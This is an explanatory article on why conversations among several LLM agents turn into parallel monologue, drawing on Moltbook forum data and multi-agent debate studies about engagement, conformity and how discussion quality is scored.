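# Why conversations among many LLM agents drift into parallel monologue

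## What a conversation among LLM agents is, and when it becomes parallel monologue

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and produces words that plausibly come next. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, with its own instructions and some means of reading and posting messages. When several agents read and post in the same place, the result looks like a group conversation. Developers set up these conversations to catch mistakes in an answer or to divide up a job, and sometimes just to see what happens.

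In a parallel monologue, agents take turns writing text that doesn't respond to what the others said. One agent states a view, the next states a different one, and a third adds its own, all in good prose. Conversations among LLM agents often go this way. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) asked whether the agents that populate a social platform engage with one another's content or "merely produce text in proximity". It is puzzling that models do the latter when they answer people so readily.

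### How a transcript becomes a prompt

An agent receives the conversation only when its turn comes. An ordinary program then gathers the earlier messages, arranges them into a single text (the prompt) and sends it to the model, which returns one message. The program stores that message, decides who goes next and builds another prompt.

The model remembers nothing between calls and has only the history that the program sends back to it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, tells them to send the full conversation history with each request and to add the model's latest reply to it. Microsoft (2026), in a guide to storing chat history, says that a service of this kind "processes the request and forgets". Some services can store the history themselves. Anthropic has a beta feature that holds the conversation on its own servers, and OpenAI's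 Responses API stores it by default. Even then, the model works from whatever history the service includes in that call.

The program supplies even an agent's record of its own remarks. Anthropic's guide points out that the earlier replies in a request need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand.

Chat models read a prompt as a series of labelled blocks. The label "system" marks standing instructions, "user" marks what the person typed and "assistant" marks what the model wrote. These labels work well for one person and one model. Suppose instead that agents A, B and C are planning a town library's $60,000 budget. All three have spoken once, A and B have spoken again, and it is C's turn.

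The program sends C four blocks. The first, labelled "system", reads: "You are C, the library's treasurer. Agree on a budget with A and B." The second, labelled "user", joins two messages: "A: A new boiler costs $40,000 and has to come first. B: Evening opening costs $30,000 and would bring in new members." The third, labelled "assistant", is C's own earlier message: "Together that is $70,000, and we have $60,000. Evening opening has to wait." The fourth, labelled "user" again, joins the two replies: "A: The engineer doubts the old boiler will last the winter. B: A grant would pay half the boiler's cost." The model writes the next "assistant" block, and the program posts it as C's reply.

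The role labels present A and B to C as a single user who wants the boiler first and also wants the evening opening. Only a letter and a colon inside the text distinguish them. This results from the design of the models and the service, not from careless programming. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the technical reference for the same service, the company trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and the service combines consecutive user messages into one turn. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies, trace this single-user design to older conversational systems, which assumed one user talking to one system. Standard chat templates still offer a single "user" role.

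In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the merged format, which puts all speakers under "user", from a "native" one that would give each speaker a separate role. The interfaces they tested, covering 26 models, had no separate roles for several users, so they merged the speakers and tried three ways of marking who was talking: a phrase with "says", a name with a colon, and XML tags (machine-readable labels around each message). They also find the single-user assumption in training. Fine-tuning teaches a model one pattern of response to one context, and training on human preferences usually reduces those preferences to one score. They study several people sharing one assistant rather than several agents talking among themselves, but the prompt has the same structure in both cases.

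A's prompt differs from C's. In A's prompt, A's own messages appear under "assistant", and the messages from B and C are merged. The three agents never hold the same transcript, because each message appears as the reader's own in one copy and as someone else's in the other two. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) attributed identical text either to the model reading it or to another agent, and found that this substantially changed the text's influence on the model's answer.

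La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, go further and argue that most LLM agents are not natively social. Developers train the models in isolation to respond to users, so any interaction between agents is a by-product of the initial instructions and the program that passes messages between them. This is a position paper, and the two-party format is so far only a suspected cause of parallel monologue. Many agents do answer each other through the same format.

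### Forum, debate and team

How often they do so depends heavily on the setting, and the research covers three.

In an open forum, agents post and comment with no shared task. The best-studied case is Moltbook, a social platform for LLM agents. Shekkizhar and Earle collected about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from it over three weeks in early 2026. Researchers also build their own forum threads. In one experiment in *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), the prompt contains the original post, the conversation so far, and a notice that it is the agent's turn, which the agent may decline. Agents in a forum need nothing from one another, and an agent loses nothing by posting a comment that answers no one.

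In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, usually with the aim of reaching a better final answer. Batra and colleagues use a typical version. Three copies of one model first answer independently. In each later round, every copy receives the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses, then answers again. Other studies use different procedures. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a router assigns each turn as a reply to one particular earlier contribution, so a debater always has something specific to answer, whereas the agents in Batra's protocol receive everything. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework in which the experimenter sets both the speaking order and which answers each agent can read. Becker's *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational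 Task-Solving* (2024) reviewed 20 studies and found that almost every one had its own rules on these two points. A figure from one debate study may therefore not carry over to another.

A working team of agents has a product to deliver. In Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a coordinating program runs the group chat. It picks the next speaker, broadcasts each reply to all the other agents and updates their histories before the next turn. In the sample run, a copywriter and a reviewer work on a slogan for an electric car. The reviewer finds the first attempt a bit abstract and suggests another, which the copywriter adopts. This is an illustration from a manual rather than a research finding, but it shows how a role can make one agent respond to another, because a reviewer's only job is to respond to what someone else wrote.

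### Four steps that can fail separately

Suppose C's next message doesn't mention B's grant. A reader of the transcript will say that C ignored B, which could mean several different things. The steps from B's message to a change in C's position are exposure, influence, engagement and revision.

Exposure means that B's message is in the text the model reads before it writes. It can fail without anyone noticing. Prompts have a maximum length, and Microsoft's guide lists the usual remedies for a history that exceeds it, including dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary. Some systems deliver only a notice that a message is waiting. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, messages normally arrive in full inside the prompt, but in one variant the agent gets only a notice and has to call a tool to read the message. Zhang, Chu and colleagues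 (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, found in a controlled test that agents repaired what they had written only after seeing the criticism itself, and that a notification was not enough. In the library, B writes, "A grant would pay half the boiler's cost." The program leaves that line out of C's prompt, and C writes, "Does anyone know of outside money for the boiler?"

A message influences an agent if it changes the position the agent would otherwise have taken, whether or not the agent's text shows it. A change in wording alone doesn't count, since the wording of any rebuttal depends on what it rebuts. For example, B writes, "A grant would pay half the boiler's cost." C, with that line in its prompt, writes, "The boiler takes $40,000, so evening opening has to wait." If C would have taken the same position without B's line, B's message did not influence C.

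To tell whether B influenced C in those two lines, someone has to run C again without B's message and compare the results. This is why Batra and colleagues argue that a transcript alone cannot establish when one agent changed another's decision. They compared agents that read their peers' messages with agents that reconsidered alone, and they forced some to answer straight after reading, before writing any reasoning. Among the answers that changed with Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer already matched the final one in 65.4% of cases in debate, against 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, 52.4% against 35.4%. A good part of the influence therefore seems to occur before the agent writes its reply.

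An agent engages with another when its text addresses a particular claim, question or objection from that agent, which a reader can check. "Great points, everyone" does not qualify. Suppose B writes, "A grant would pay half the boiler's cost," and C, the treasurer, replies, "We can afford both after all." C is right only if the grant exists, because the total is then $50,000, with $20,000 for the boiler and $30,000 for the evenings. B's message very probably influenced C, but C doesn't mention the grant, so A would not know why C had changed position. Engagement can also fail on a large scale. On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found that challenged authors returned to the discussion in 1.2% of cases, compared with 40.9% in matched Reddit communities.

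Revision means that the agent's stated answer or position changes after the exchange. B writes, "A grant would pay half the boiler's cost," and C writes, "B, that grant pays out a year after the work, so we still need the full $40,000 now." C has responded to B's specific claim without changing its position. That may be reasonable, since C may know more about the grant. Qian's debaters behaved similarly on 50 opinion questions. They replied repeatedly to one another's arguments, but their first and last positions chose the same option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct option, so keeping the same position was not an error. Failing to revise looks worse in the 3,211 debates that Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. All of those debates ended in a wrong answer, and agents often failed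 to update after receiving a correction.

An agent can also revise its answer without any influence from its peers, because models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tests for this with parallel runs of the same case, one of which shows the agent no peer's view. Of 5,200 cases in which a group of GPT-4o agents had disagreed on a question, the agent's answer was stable under reflection alone in 3,277. In the remaining cases, more than a third of the total, a changed answer after a debate could not safely be attributed to the other agents.

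On this scheme, parallel monologue is a lasting failure of engagement by several participants. A single unresponsive message doesn't count, nor does silence from an agent with nothing to add. Failed exposure can cause parallel monologue, and from the outside it can look exactly like indifference. Failed revision is different, because two agents who answer each other's objections to the end and remain unconvinced have had a real argument. Parallel monologue can occur with or without influence, since agents can affect each other a good deal even when every message reads as if it were addressed to no one.

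### Look-alikes, and the word "drift"

Two other failures are easy to confuse with parallel monologue. Sometimes a pair of agents gets stuck repeating a phrase, each thanking the other for the thanks. The transcript is just as empty, but for nearly the opposite reason, because each message follows the previous one too closely. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in which an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner, as if C stopped being the treasurer and began pleading for evening opening in B's words.

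The other is a group that agrees too fast, a frequent problem in the debates Pitre and colleagues studied. Agents there adopt a shared answer before any of them has checked it. This can happen in the same conversation as parallel monologue, even though the agents' positions change. For example, three agents may converge on one figure within a round while each message only restates its author's own reasoning. The agents have then fully revised their answers while barely engaging with one another, so neither revision nor engagement is a reliable measure of the other.

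The word "drift" implies that the agents began by answering each other and later stopped, which needs checking. Some failures do develop over time. Echoing arises as the interaction lengthens, past seven or so agent turns, and Becker describes a "problem drift" in which long discussions wander from the requirements of the task (though agents could do this while still answering each other attentively). But on the forum Moltbook, 95% of comments reply to the original post and only 5% to another comment, so most threads had little dialogue to begin with. A top-level comment can still respond to an earlier one, which the reply structure alone wouldn't show. Finding out whether agents stopped engaging or never started requires scoring engagement at each turn, starting with the first turn at which an agent has anything to answer. A score that starts high and falls would suggest that the cause is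 the length of the conversation or messages lost along the way. If the score is low from the start, the format, the instructions or the training is a more likely cause.

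## How agents behave in an open forum

Moltbook opened on January 27, 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", and other agents vote and comment on the posts. Agents can also reply to comments, so a discussion can branch. People create the agents and can read the discussions, but only agents are allowed to post.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they take part. The owner installs a Moltbook add-on, which instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from the site at regular intervals (every few hours at first, every 30 minutes from February 5) and carry it out. The agent looks at the feed, perhaps comments or writes a post, and leaves. It doesn't wait for replies, and it discovers them only if something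 on a later visit leads it back to the thread.

The site grew very fast and then shrank. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments written by some 185,000 active agents up to October 6. Around 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week of the launch. That number has since fallen more than tenfold, though the remaining agents still write roughly 10,000 posts a day. Meta bought the site in March, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The broadcaster DW reported that Meta did not disclose the price and hired the two founders for its AI division.

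### Comments and the posts above them

Shekkizhar and Earle merged three public collections of Moltbook data to get their 3.5 million comments. About 95% of those comments sit directly under a post rather than under another comment. They can still be part of a conversation, because a post is also another agent's message, and a comment that responds to its claim engages with the agent who wrote it. Whether they are depends on whether the comments have anything to do with their posts.

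To find out, Shekkizhar and Earle gave each comment a specificity score. They took the words that carry content, leaving out ones like "the" and "has", and divided the number of words that appear in both comment and post by the number that appear in either. This is the overlap, and it runs from 0 to 1. They then computed the overlap between the same comment and ten random posts, and subtracted the average:

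specificity = overlap with the actual post − average overlap with ten random posts

Suppose an agent posts, "Our library boiler failed overnight," and another comments, "Has the boiler failed before?" The content words are "library", "boiler", "failed" and "overnight" in the post, and "boiler" and "failed" in the comment. Two words appear in both texts and four appear in either, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Suppose also that one of the ten random posts reads, "Failed trades taught me patience," and the other nine share nothing with the comment. That post and the comment share one of five distinct content words, an overlap of 0.2, so the average over all ten is 0.02. The comment's specificity is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. A comment like "Great insight, everyone!" would score zero, or slightly less if a random post contained the word "great".

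In a sample of about 50,000 comments, the median comment shared no content words with its post. About 65% of comments shared no more vocabulary with their own post than with random posts.

Counting shared words misses paraphrases. "Old heating systems often die in winter" is a sensible reply to the boiler post but would score zero. Shekkizhar and Earle therefore also compared the texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were related to it in meaning. That leaves about 40% of all sampled comments generic on both measures, which is a safer figure than 65% but still a large share.

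Shared words don't prove engagement either, since an advertisement can repeat a post's words, so the two researchers also had an LLM judge 2,000 pairs of posts and comments. One post boasted that a payment network could handle over 1,000 transactions per second. The judge gave the top score to a comment objecting that speed was the easy part and that the figure meant little if it depended on a few large operators. Another post complained that most product roadmaps are just mood boards, and received the unrelated comment "I find myself contemplating the nature of digital existence".

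The judge classified 28% of the comments as spam, 22% as off-topic and 13% as substantive. These percentages don't describe Moltbook as a whole, because the researchers deliberately drew three-quarters of the sample from comments with zero or negative specificity. The ratings are more useful as a check on the word-based specificity score. On a five-point scale of responsiveness, comments with high specificity averaged 3.29, compared with 1.38 for those with none.

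The subject of the comment about digital existence is fairly typical. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) examined 485 Moltbook threads and found that agents often turned ordinary topics into discussions of AI identity, whereas people had responded to particular cultural or personal situations. This may be partly because agents' posts give commenters fewer details to respond to. According to *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026), agents' posts about programming contain fewer software versions, error descriptions and steps for reproducing a fault than developers' discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

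Shekkizhar and Earle also measured novelty, the share of words in each comment that no earlier comment under the same post had used. Novelty fell from 82% for the second comment to 32.3% for the fifteenth and 9.7% for the thirtieth. They conclude that later agents mostly repeat what earlier ones said.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The stock of words already used grows with every comment, so novelty would fall in a human discussion too, and the paper gives no human figures for comparison. A bigger problem is that an agent that answers an earlier comment will reuse some of its words. For example, "That grant pays out a year late" scores lower on novelty if someone has already mentioned the grant, even though it is the kind of reply that parallel monologue lacks. A low score can therefore result from either repetition or engagement.

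Their comparison of direct comments with replies to other comments is more informative. Replies had an average overlap of 0.095 with the comment they answered, while comments placed directly under a post had an overlap of 0.024 with that post. Part of this difference may come from the formula, because a long post adds many words to the denominator and so lowers the score. The share of texts with no overlap doesn't have this problem, since a longer post offers more chances of a match, and it was 27% for replies and 56% for direct comments. Agents seem to respond better when they answer one particular comment, though Shekkizhar and Earle warn that the agents that use the reply function may be the more capable ones.

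### Replies, compared with Reddit

Replies to comments are rare on Moltbook, but that would matter less if people rarely replied to each other's comments either. Zhang and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar subjects. Philosophy had an exact counterpart, but they had to pair Moltbook's AI community with Reddit's science community. They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021, before LLM text became common there, and left out Moltbook communities where five agents had written more than half of the replies.

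On average, 6.4% of comments in the Moltbook communities replied to another comment, compared with 66.3% in the paired Reddit communities. The highest figure in any Moltbook community was 7.8%, and the lowest in any Reddit community was 48.1%.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how often authors came back after a challenge, which they define as a reply that disputes an earlier message or asks for evidence or clarification. Challenged authors returned 1.2% of the time on Moltbook and 40.9% of the time on Reddit. In Moltbook's philosophy community, the researchers classified 171 of 1,520 replies to comments as challenges, and two of those drew a follow-up.

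These numbers depend on how the researchers identified challenges. A program searched replies for phrases such as "source?", "disagree" and "that's wrong", but also for "actually", "rule" and "stop". It matched these even inside longer words, so "unstoppable" would have counted as a challenge. When GPT-5.4 judged 50 of the flagged replies from each site, it confirmed 66% of those from Reddit and only 22% of those from Moltbook. Most of the flagged Moltbook replies were apparently not challenges, so agents that left them unanswered were not ignoring a challenge.

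A flagged challenge drew a reply from somebody, not necessarily its target, in 1.8% of cases on Moltbook and 58.8% on Reddit. If every one of those replies answered a real challenge, dividing each rate by the share of flagged challenges that were real raises it to about 8.4% on Moltbook and 89.2% on Reddit. This correction lowers the ratio of Reddit's rate to Moltbook's from about 33 to about 11, but widens the gap between them from 57 to almost 81 percentage points.

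Both corrected rates are upper limits, because some replies surely went to comments that were not challenges. If replies were just as common after false challenges as after real ones, the original rates would need no correction. The true ratio therefore probably lies between 11 and 33. The same division puts the return of challenged authors at no more than about 5% on Moltbook and 62% on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the count without the most ambiguous phrases, which cut the Moltbook challenges from about 1,000 to 231. Authors then returned in 1.5% of cases on Moltbook and 44.5% on Reddit, barely changing the result, so the detector's poor accuracy did not create the gap.

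Reddit and Moltbook differ mostly in whether anyone continues an exchange at all, so the gap between them does not show that agents specifically avoid criticism. On Reddit, authors returned after a challenge only 6.1 percentage points more often than after an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread. On Moltbook, authors almost never returned after either.

The few agents that did return often gave a substantive reply. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 of the 231 clearer challenges and looked closely at the nine that had any follow-up. The author had returned in eight, and GPT-5.4 and a second LLM judge agreed that four of those exchanges contained a real clarification, concession or piece of evidence. Nine cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the group's controlled experiment, in which agents repaired their claims far more often once they could see the criticism.

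Open disagreement is rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to what they answered. It classified 64.6% as having no argumentative connection, 34.2% as support and only 0.01% as conflict. The conflict figure is probably too low. Even if only 22% of the flagged challenges in Zhang and colleagues' five communities were real, there would be about 220 among some 94,000 comments. That is still very few, but it is more than 20 times the rate Zerhoudi and colleagues report. Their classifier also detected more unrelated replies and more paraphrase deeper in a chain, which is the closest thing in the forum data to a conversation that drifts.

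Another sign of exchange is reciprocity, meaning that agents reply to the agents that reply to them. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that if one agent had replied to another during Moltbook's first three and a half days, there was about a 20% chance that the other had ever replied to it, compared with 30% to 70% in some human networks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, also found little two-way exchange about five days after launch. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured reciprocity at 3.3% over 40 days. The lower figure need not mean that agents became less responsive, because there were many more agents by then and the group's data lacked some of the deeper replies. Reciprocity is also a loose measure of conversation, since two agents that comment on each other's posts a week apart count as reciprocal.

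Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of Moltbook authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own thread. For comparison, they give a figure for Reddit, where authors take part in about 30% to 40% of their threads, against 8.6% on Moltbook.

### After the launch

De Marzo and colleagues find more similarity to human forums. As on Reddit, a few posts attract many comments while most attract few. Interest in a post also fades at about the same rate as on Twitter, so a ten-hour-old post gains comments roughly a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old one. But these patterns concern only how many comments arrive and when. They could appear even if no comment responded to what others had written, as long as agents tended to comment on the posts at the top of the feed.

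Agents react to some features of a post. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts drew many more replies than neutral or positive ones, and that the replies were mostly neutral. This suggests that what a post says affects whether agents reply to it, but it doesn't show that their replies address the post's claims.

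The shape of threads is more direct evidence of engagement. After removing spam, De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat, meaning that every comment replied directly to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues had found that 85.6% of threads were flat, but they counted every thread with at least one comment, and a thread with a single comment is always flat.

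The larger discussions were still shallow, with a median depth of three (a comment, a reply to it, and a reply to that reply). A thread of 25 comments needs only one such chain to have a depth of three, so most of the other comments may still be answering the post. As discussions grew, they mainly gained more comments side by side and didn't get much deeper. Earlier research that Holtz cites found that Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more once a conversation develops.

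At launch, thread depths clustered around one typical value, but over the full eight months they clustered around two. De Marzo and colleagues don't establish why, but a change to the checklist that agents fetched from Moltbook may have contributed. Until about March 1, the checklist had no step for checking replies to their own posts. The new version made answering those replies the top priority.

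This affects almost all the figures on returning authors, because they come from weeks when the site's routine did not send agents back to their threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked whether the new checklist helped, but they had only four days of data from after the change. Authors took part in 13.1% of their threads before the change and 12.7% after it. Some of the checklist's other new instructions seem to have worked at once. Posts per day fell by 48% after it told agents not to post merely because time had passed.

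### Spam and hidden instructions

Spam distorts any figure for the whole site. De Marzo and colleagues found floods of repetitive comments under 0.8% of posts, and these made up about half of the comments they had stored. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of another message. Shekkizhar and Earle did not remove spam before measuring specificity, so some of their generic comments come from programs that were never meant to converse. But spam can't explain the flat threads, because Zhang and colleagues left out communities dominated by a few accounts and still found that only 6.4% of comments replied to another comment.

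Researchers also can't see which model wrote a message or what its owner told it to do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the instructions for one experimental Moltbook agent, which encourage it to comment without asking and say it is "better to engage than stay silent". An agent with that instruction has a reason to comment even when it has nothing to say. People wrote some messages themselves. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who had used a security flaw to write under an agent's name.

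Moltbook is limited as evidence mainly because its agents have nothing to settle together and the site doesn't reward replies. An agent that leaves a challenge unanswered may not have seen it, may have had no instruction to go back, or may have had no use for the answer. The public posts and comments look the same in each case.

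## How agents behave in structured debates

A structured debate removes several obstacles that agents face on Moltbook. The agents all discuss the same question, the program puts the others' answers into each agent's prompt, and every agent gets a turn in every round. If debaters still talk past one another, it is unlikely to be because they didn't see the replies.

Debating agents behave differently from agents in a forum. They usually take some notice of one another, and their most common problem seems to be agreeing too soon. But researchers mostly study debates by tracking how the answers change, which reveals little about whether the agents addressed each other's points. There is therefore less evidence on engagement than the number of studies suggests.

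### What goes wrong in failed debates

Pitre and colleagues took their 3,211 failed debates from 7,300 runs on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Most runs had three, five or seven agents. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. All are well behind today's best models.

In most of these debates, as in those of Batra and colleagues, the agents first answered independently and later revised their answers, but here they also saw each other's confidence scores. In the later rounds, the agents were instructed to evaluate briefly whether the others had stronger evidence or reasoning, so engagement was part of the task. A debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds.

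An LLM then summarised each failed debate and tagged what had gone wrong, often giving one debate several tags. It tagged communication failures in only 456 debates, or 14.2%. In 186 of these, an agent contributed little or nothing, for example by repeating the others or returning a blank response. In 156, agents ignored good evidence or let weak reasoning pass with little challenge. Consensus failures, in which the group settles on an answer in a flawed way, appeared in 83.4% of debates, and recovery failures in 94.9%.

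A recovery failure means the group had a chance to fix a mistake, such as a correction or a disagreement, but didn't end up with the better-supported answer. Almost any debate that includes disagreement and ends with the wrong answer fits that description, so the 94.9% figure is less informative than it sounds. The premature consensus figure is more useful. In 1,913 debates (59.6%), agents converged early or followed the majority without checking the answer themselves. Of those debates, 1,053 were tagged as conformity, meaning that agents agreed because others did.

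On these counts, agreeing too early is about four times as common as all the communication failures together. Part of that gap exists because Pitre and colleagues assigned each tag to only one category. An agent that ignores a correction may have failed both to engage with it and to revise its answer, but the taxonomy counts this as a recovery failure. Two of the recovery tags, covering 697 and 494 debates, describe corrections that were ignored or weakly adopted.

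Even if every one of those cases were a failure to engage, and none overlapped with each other or with the 186 and 156 debates above, the total would be 1,533 debates, or 47.7%, still below the 59.6% for premature consensus. The true figure must be lower, since some labels surely overlap and some agents may have discussed a correction before rejecting it.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer. The comparison leaves out programming and weights the failed debates to match the mix of subjects in the successful ones, so its percentages differ from those above.

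| Type of failure | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus (all kinds) | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Communication | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |

Communication failures were almost twice as common in the successful debates as in the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to the labelling. For the successful debates, the LLM listed any error it could support with a quotation, without knowing how the debate had ended, and picked up many minor lapses. For the failed debates, the prompt was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong.

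That difference could distort the other rows too. An LLM that knows a group got the answer wrong will readily call its agreement premature, whereas quick agreement on a right answer looks efficient. A smaller set of 304 debates avoids this problem because the LLM that labelled them didn't know which had reached the right answer. The set pairs a correct and an incorrect debate on the same question. The LLM found premature consensus in 134 debates (44%), split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. The labels are not perfectly stable, since two separate labelling runs agreed on 81% of the debates. Still, premature consensus may be a general habit of debating agents rather than what separates failed debates from successful ones.

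The closest measure of failed engagement comes from the same set, where 136 of 303 debates (45%) had a visible disagreement that was "never adjudicated on substance". These debates ended in a split, or the agents settled the disagreement by majority, by confidence or because one side went quiet. The set favours debates of three rounds or more, in which disagreement has often lasted longer, so the rate is probably lower in debates generally. But it suggests that the 14.2% figure for communication failures misses many cases of failed engagement. Debaters seldom ignore each other completely, but they often leave the point in dispute unresolved.

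### Agents in a wrong majority

A harder test of whether agents listen to each other is how a group treats a correct minority. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, groups that started with a wrong majority reached the right answer about a third of the time. Groups overrode a correct minority more often than they adopted its answer. With three agents, they overrode it in 11.4% of all debates and adopted its answer in 7.9%. With seven agents, those figures were 17.7% and 2.5%.

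Contributions with little content were also more common in larger groups, appearing in 14.7% of failed debates among seven agents, compared with 4.4% of the other debates. Group size alone would produce some of this gap, because seven agents have more than twice as many chances as three to write such a contribution.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied majorities more closely with a type of logic puzzle. Each character in the puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel claims that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. The agents, usually three, first assign a role to every character. They then go through the characters one at a time, taking turns to argue about each one's role before deciding whether to change their answers.

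This format always gives an agent something specific to respond to. The accuracy of the group's majority answer rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it on four-character puzzles, and from 3.3% to 36% on eight-character puzzles. Wu and colleagues varied six factors, but not whether the agents had peers, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle again step by step.

Agents usually stayed with the majority they started in. Those that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. These corrections were rare but were the changes most strongly linked to the group's final accuracy.

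Wu and colleagues ask whether the agents respond to each other or are "speaking past one another". To find out, they check whether agents revise their positions and whether the others adopt a correct minority answer. But these signs don't distinguish an agent that considers an objection, answers it badly and keeps its wrong answer from one that skips the objection.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, also rated the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed the well-rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while the rate for those that didn't was mostly below 55%. This is evidence that an argument's content matters, not only the number of agents behind it. But in a puzzle with one solution, a sound argument usually leads to that solution, so following sound arguments is hard to separate from being right.

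### Scores based on changes of position

Many debates have no correct answer to check against, so *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores for the discussion itself. The agents, running on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 14B (all old models now), played city-planning stakeholders and US politicians. In each round, an agent rates its agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and explains its rating. An LLM judge reads the explanation and the earlier turns, then scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1.

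Two of the scores have names that suggest they measure whether agents answer each other. The first is engagement:

engagement = sum of (reasoning quality × size of the change in stance) ÷ (number of agents × number of rounds after the first)

The sum runs over every agent and every round after the first. Despite its name, this score measures revision, so an agent that doesn't change its stance adds nothing, whatever it writes.

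Responsiveness depends on the direction of the change. An agent passes the test in a given round if its new stance is closer than its old one to the average stance that the other agents held in the previous round:

|new stance − others' previous average| < |old stance − others' previous average|

Each pass counts in proportion to the quality of the agent's reasoning. The paper describes this test and the weighting but gives no complete formula, so the example below averages the results over agents and rounds, as the engagement score does.

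Suppose the three library agents debate the statement "The boiler should come before evening opening" for two rounds. A and C strongly agree, and B mildly disagrees. In the second round, A repeats that the boiler is old. B writes only, "On reflection, I agree." C keeps its view and answers both of B's earlier arguments, explaining that the grant arrives a year late and that new members would not stay in a cold building.

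| Agent | Stance, round 1 | Stance, round 2 | Reasoning quality | Adds to engagement | Adds to responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

B passes the responsiveness test because it moved from three points to one point away from the others' average of 2. The debate scores 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 for engagement and 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1 for responsiveness. Both scores come entirely from B, which gave in without mentioning anyone's argument. C answered everything B had raised but added nothing to either score, and both would be the same if C had written a single word.

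The quality rating is meant to prevent this, and it helps a little, since a strict judge might give B's message 0.1 or even 0. But C scores zero whatever its rating, because the rating is multiplied by a change of zero. The debaters in Qian's study of opinion questions kept replying to each other's arguments but nearly always ended with the option they started with, so they would probably score very low too.

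Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues tested the responsiveness and engagement scores by instructing agents to debate badly. When agents ignored each other, responsiveness fell by 79%, so the score detects obvious parallel monologue. When agents agreed without evidence, engagement fell by 64% but responsiveness fell by only 31%, so the responsiveness score detects empty agreement less well.

They also asked people to compare 60 pairs of debates in each of the two settings and choose the one with the better discussion. Responsiveness matched the majority's choice in 67% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the setting and the model, and engagement matched it in 61% to 68%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ratings from an LLM judge matched it in 56% to 63%, and checking whether the agents had reached consensus matched it in 51% to 57%.

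People evidently tend to prefer debates in which someone changes position for a decent reason. But with 60 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the advantage over an LLM judge is uncertain. The result also concerns whole debates, so it doesn't show that a low score identifies an agent that failed to answer the others, and in C's case it would not.

When most agents started with a wrong answer, debates with high scores across all the process measures reached the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Some of this difference is built into the scoring, because the engagement score for multiple-choice questions counts switches between options, and a wrong majority can rarely be corrected unless an agent switches.

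### Whether longer debates get worse

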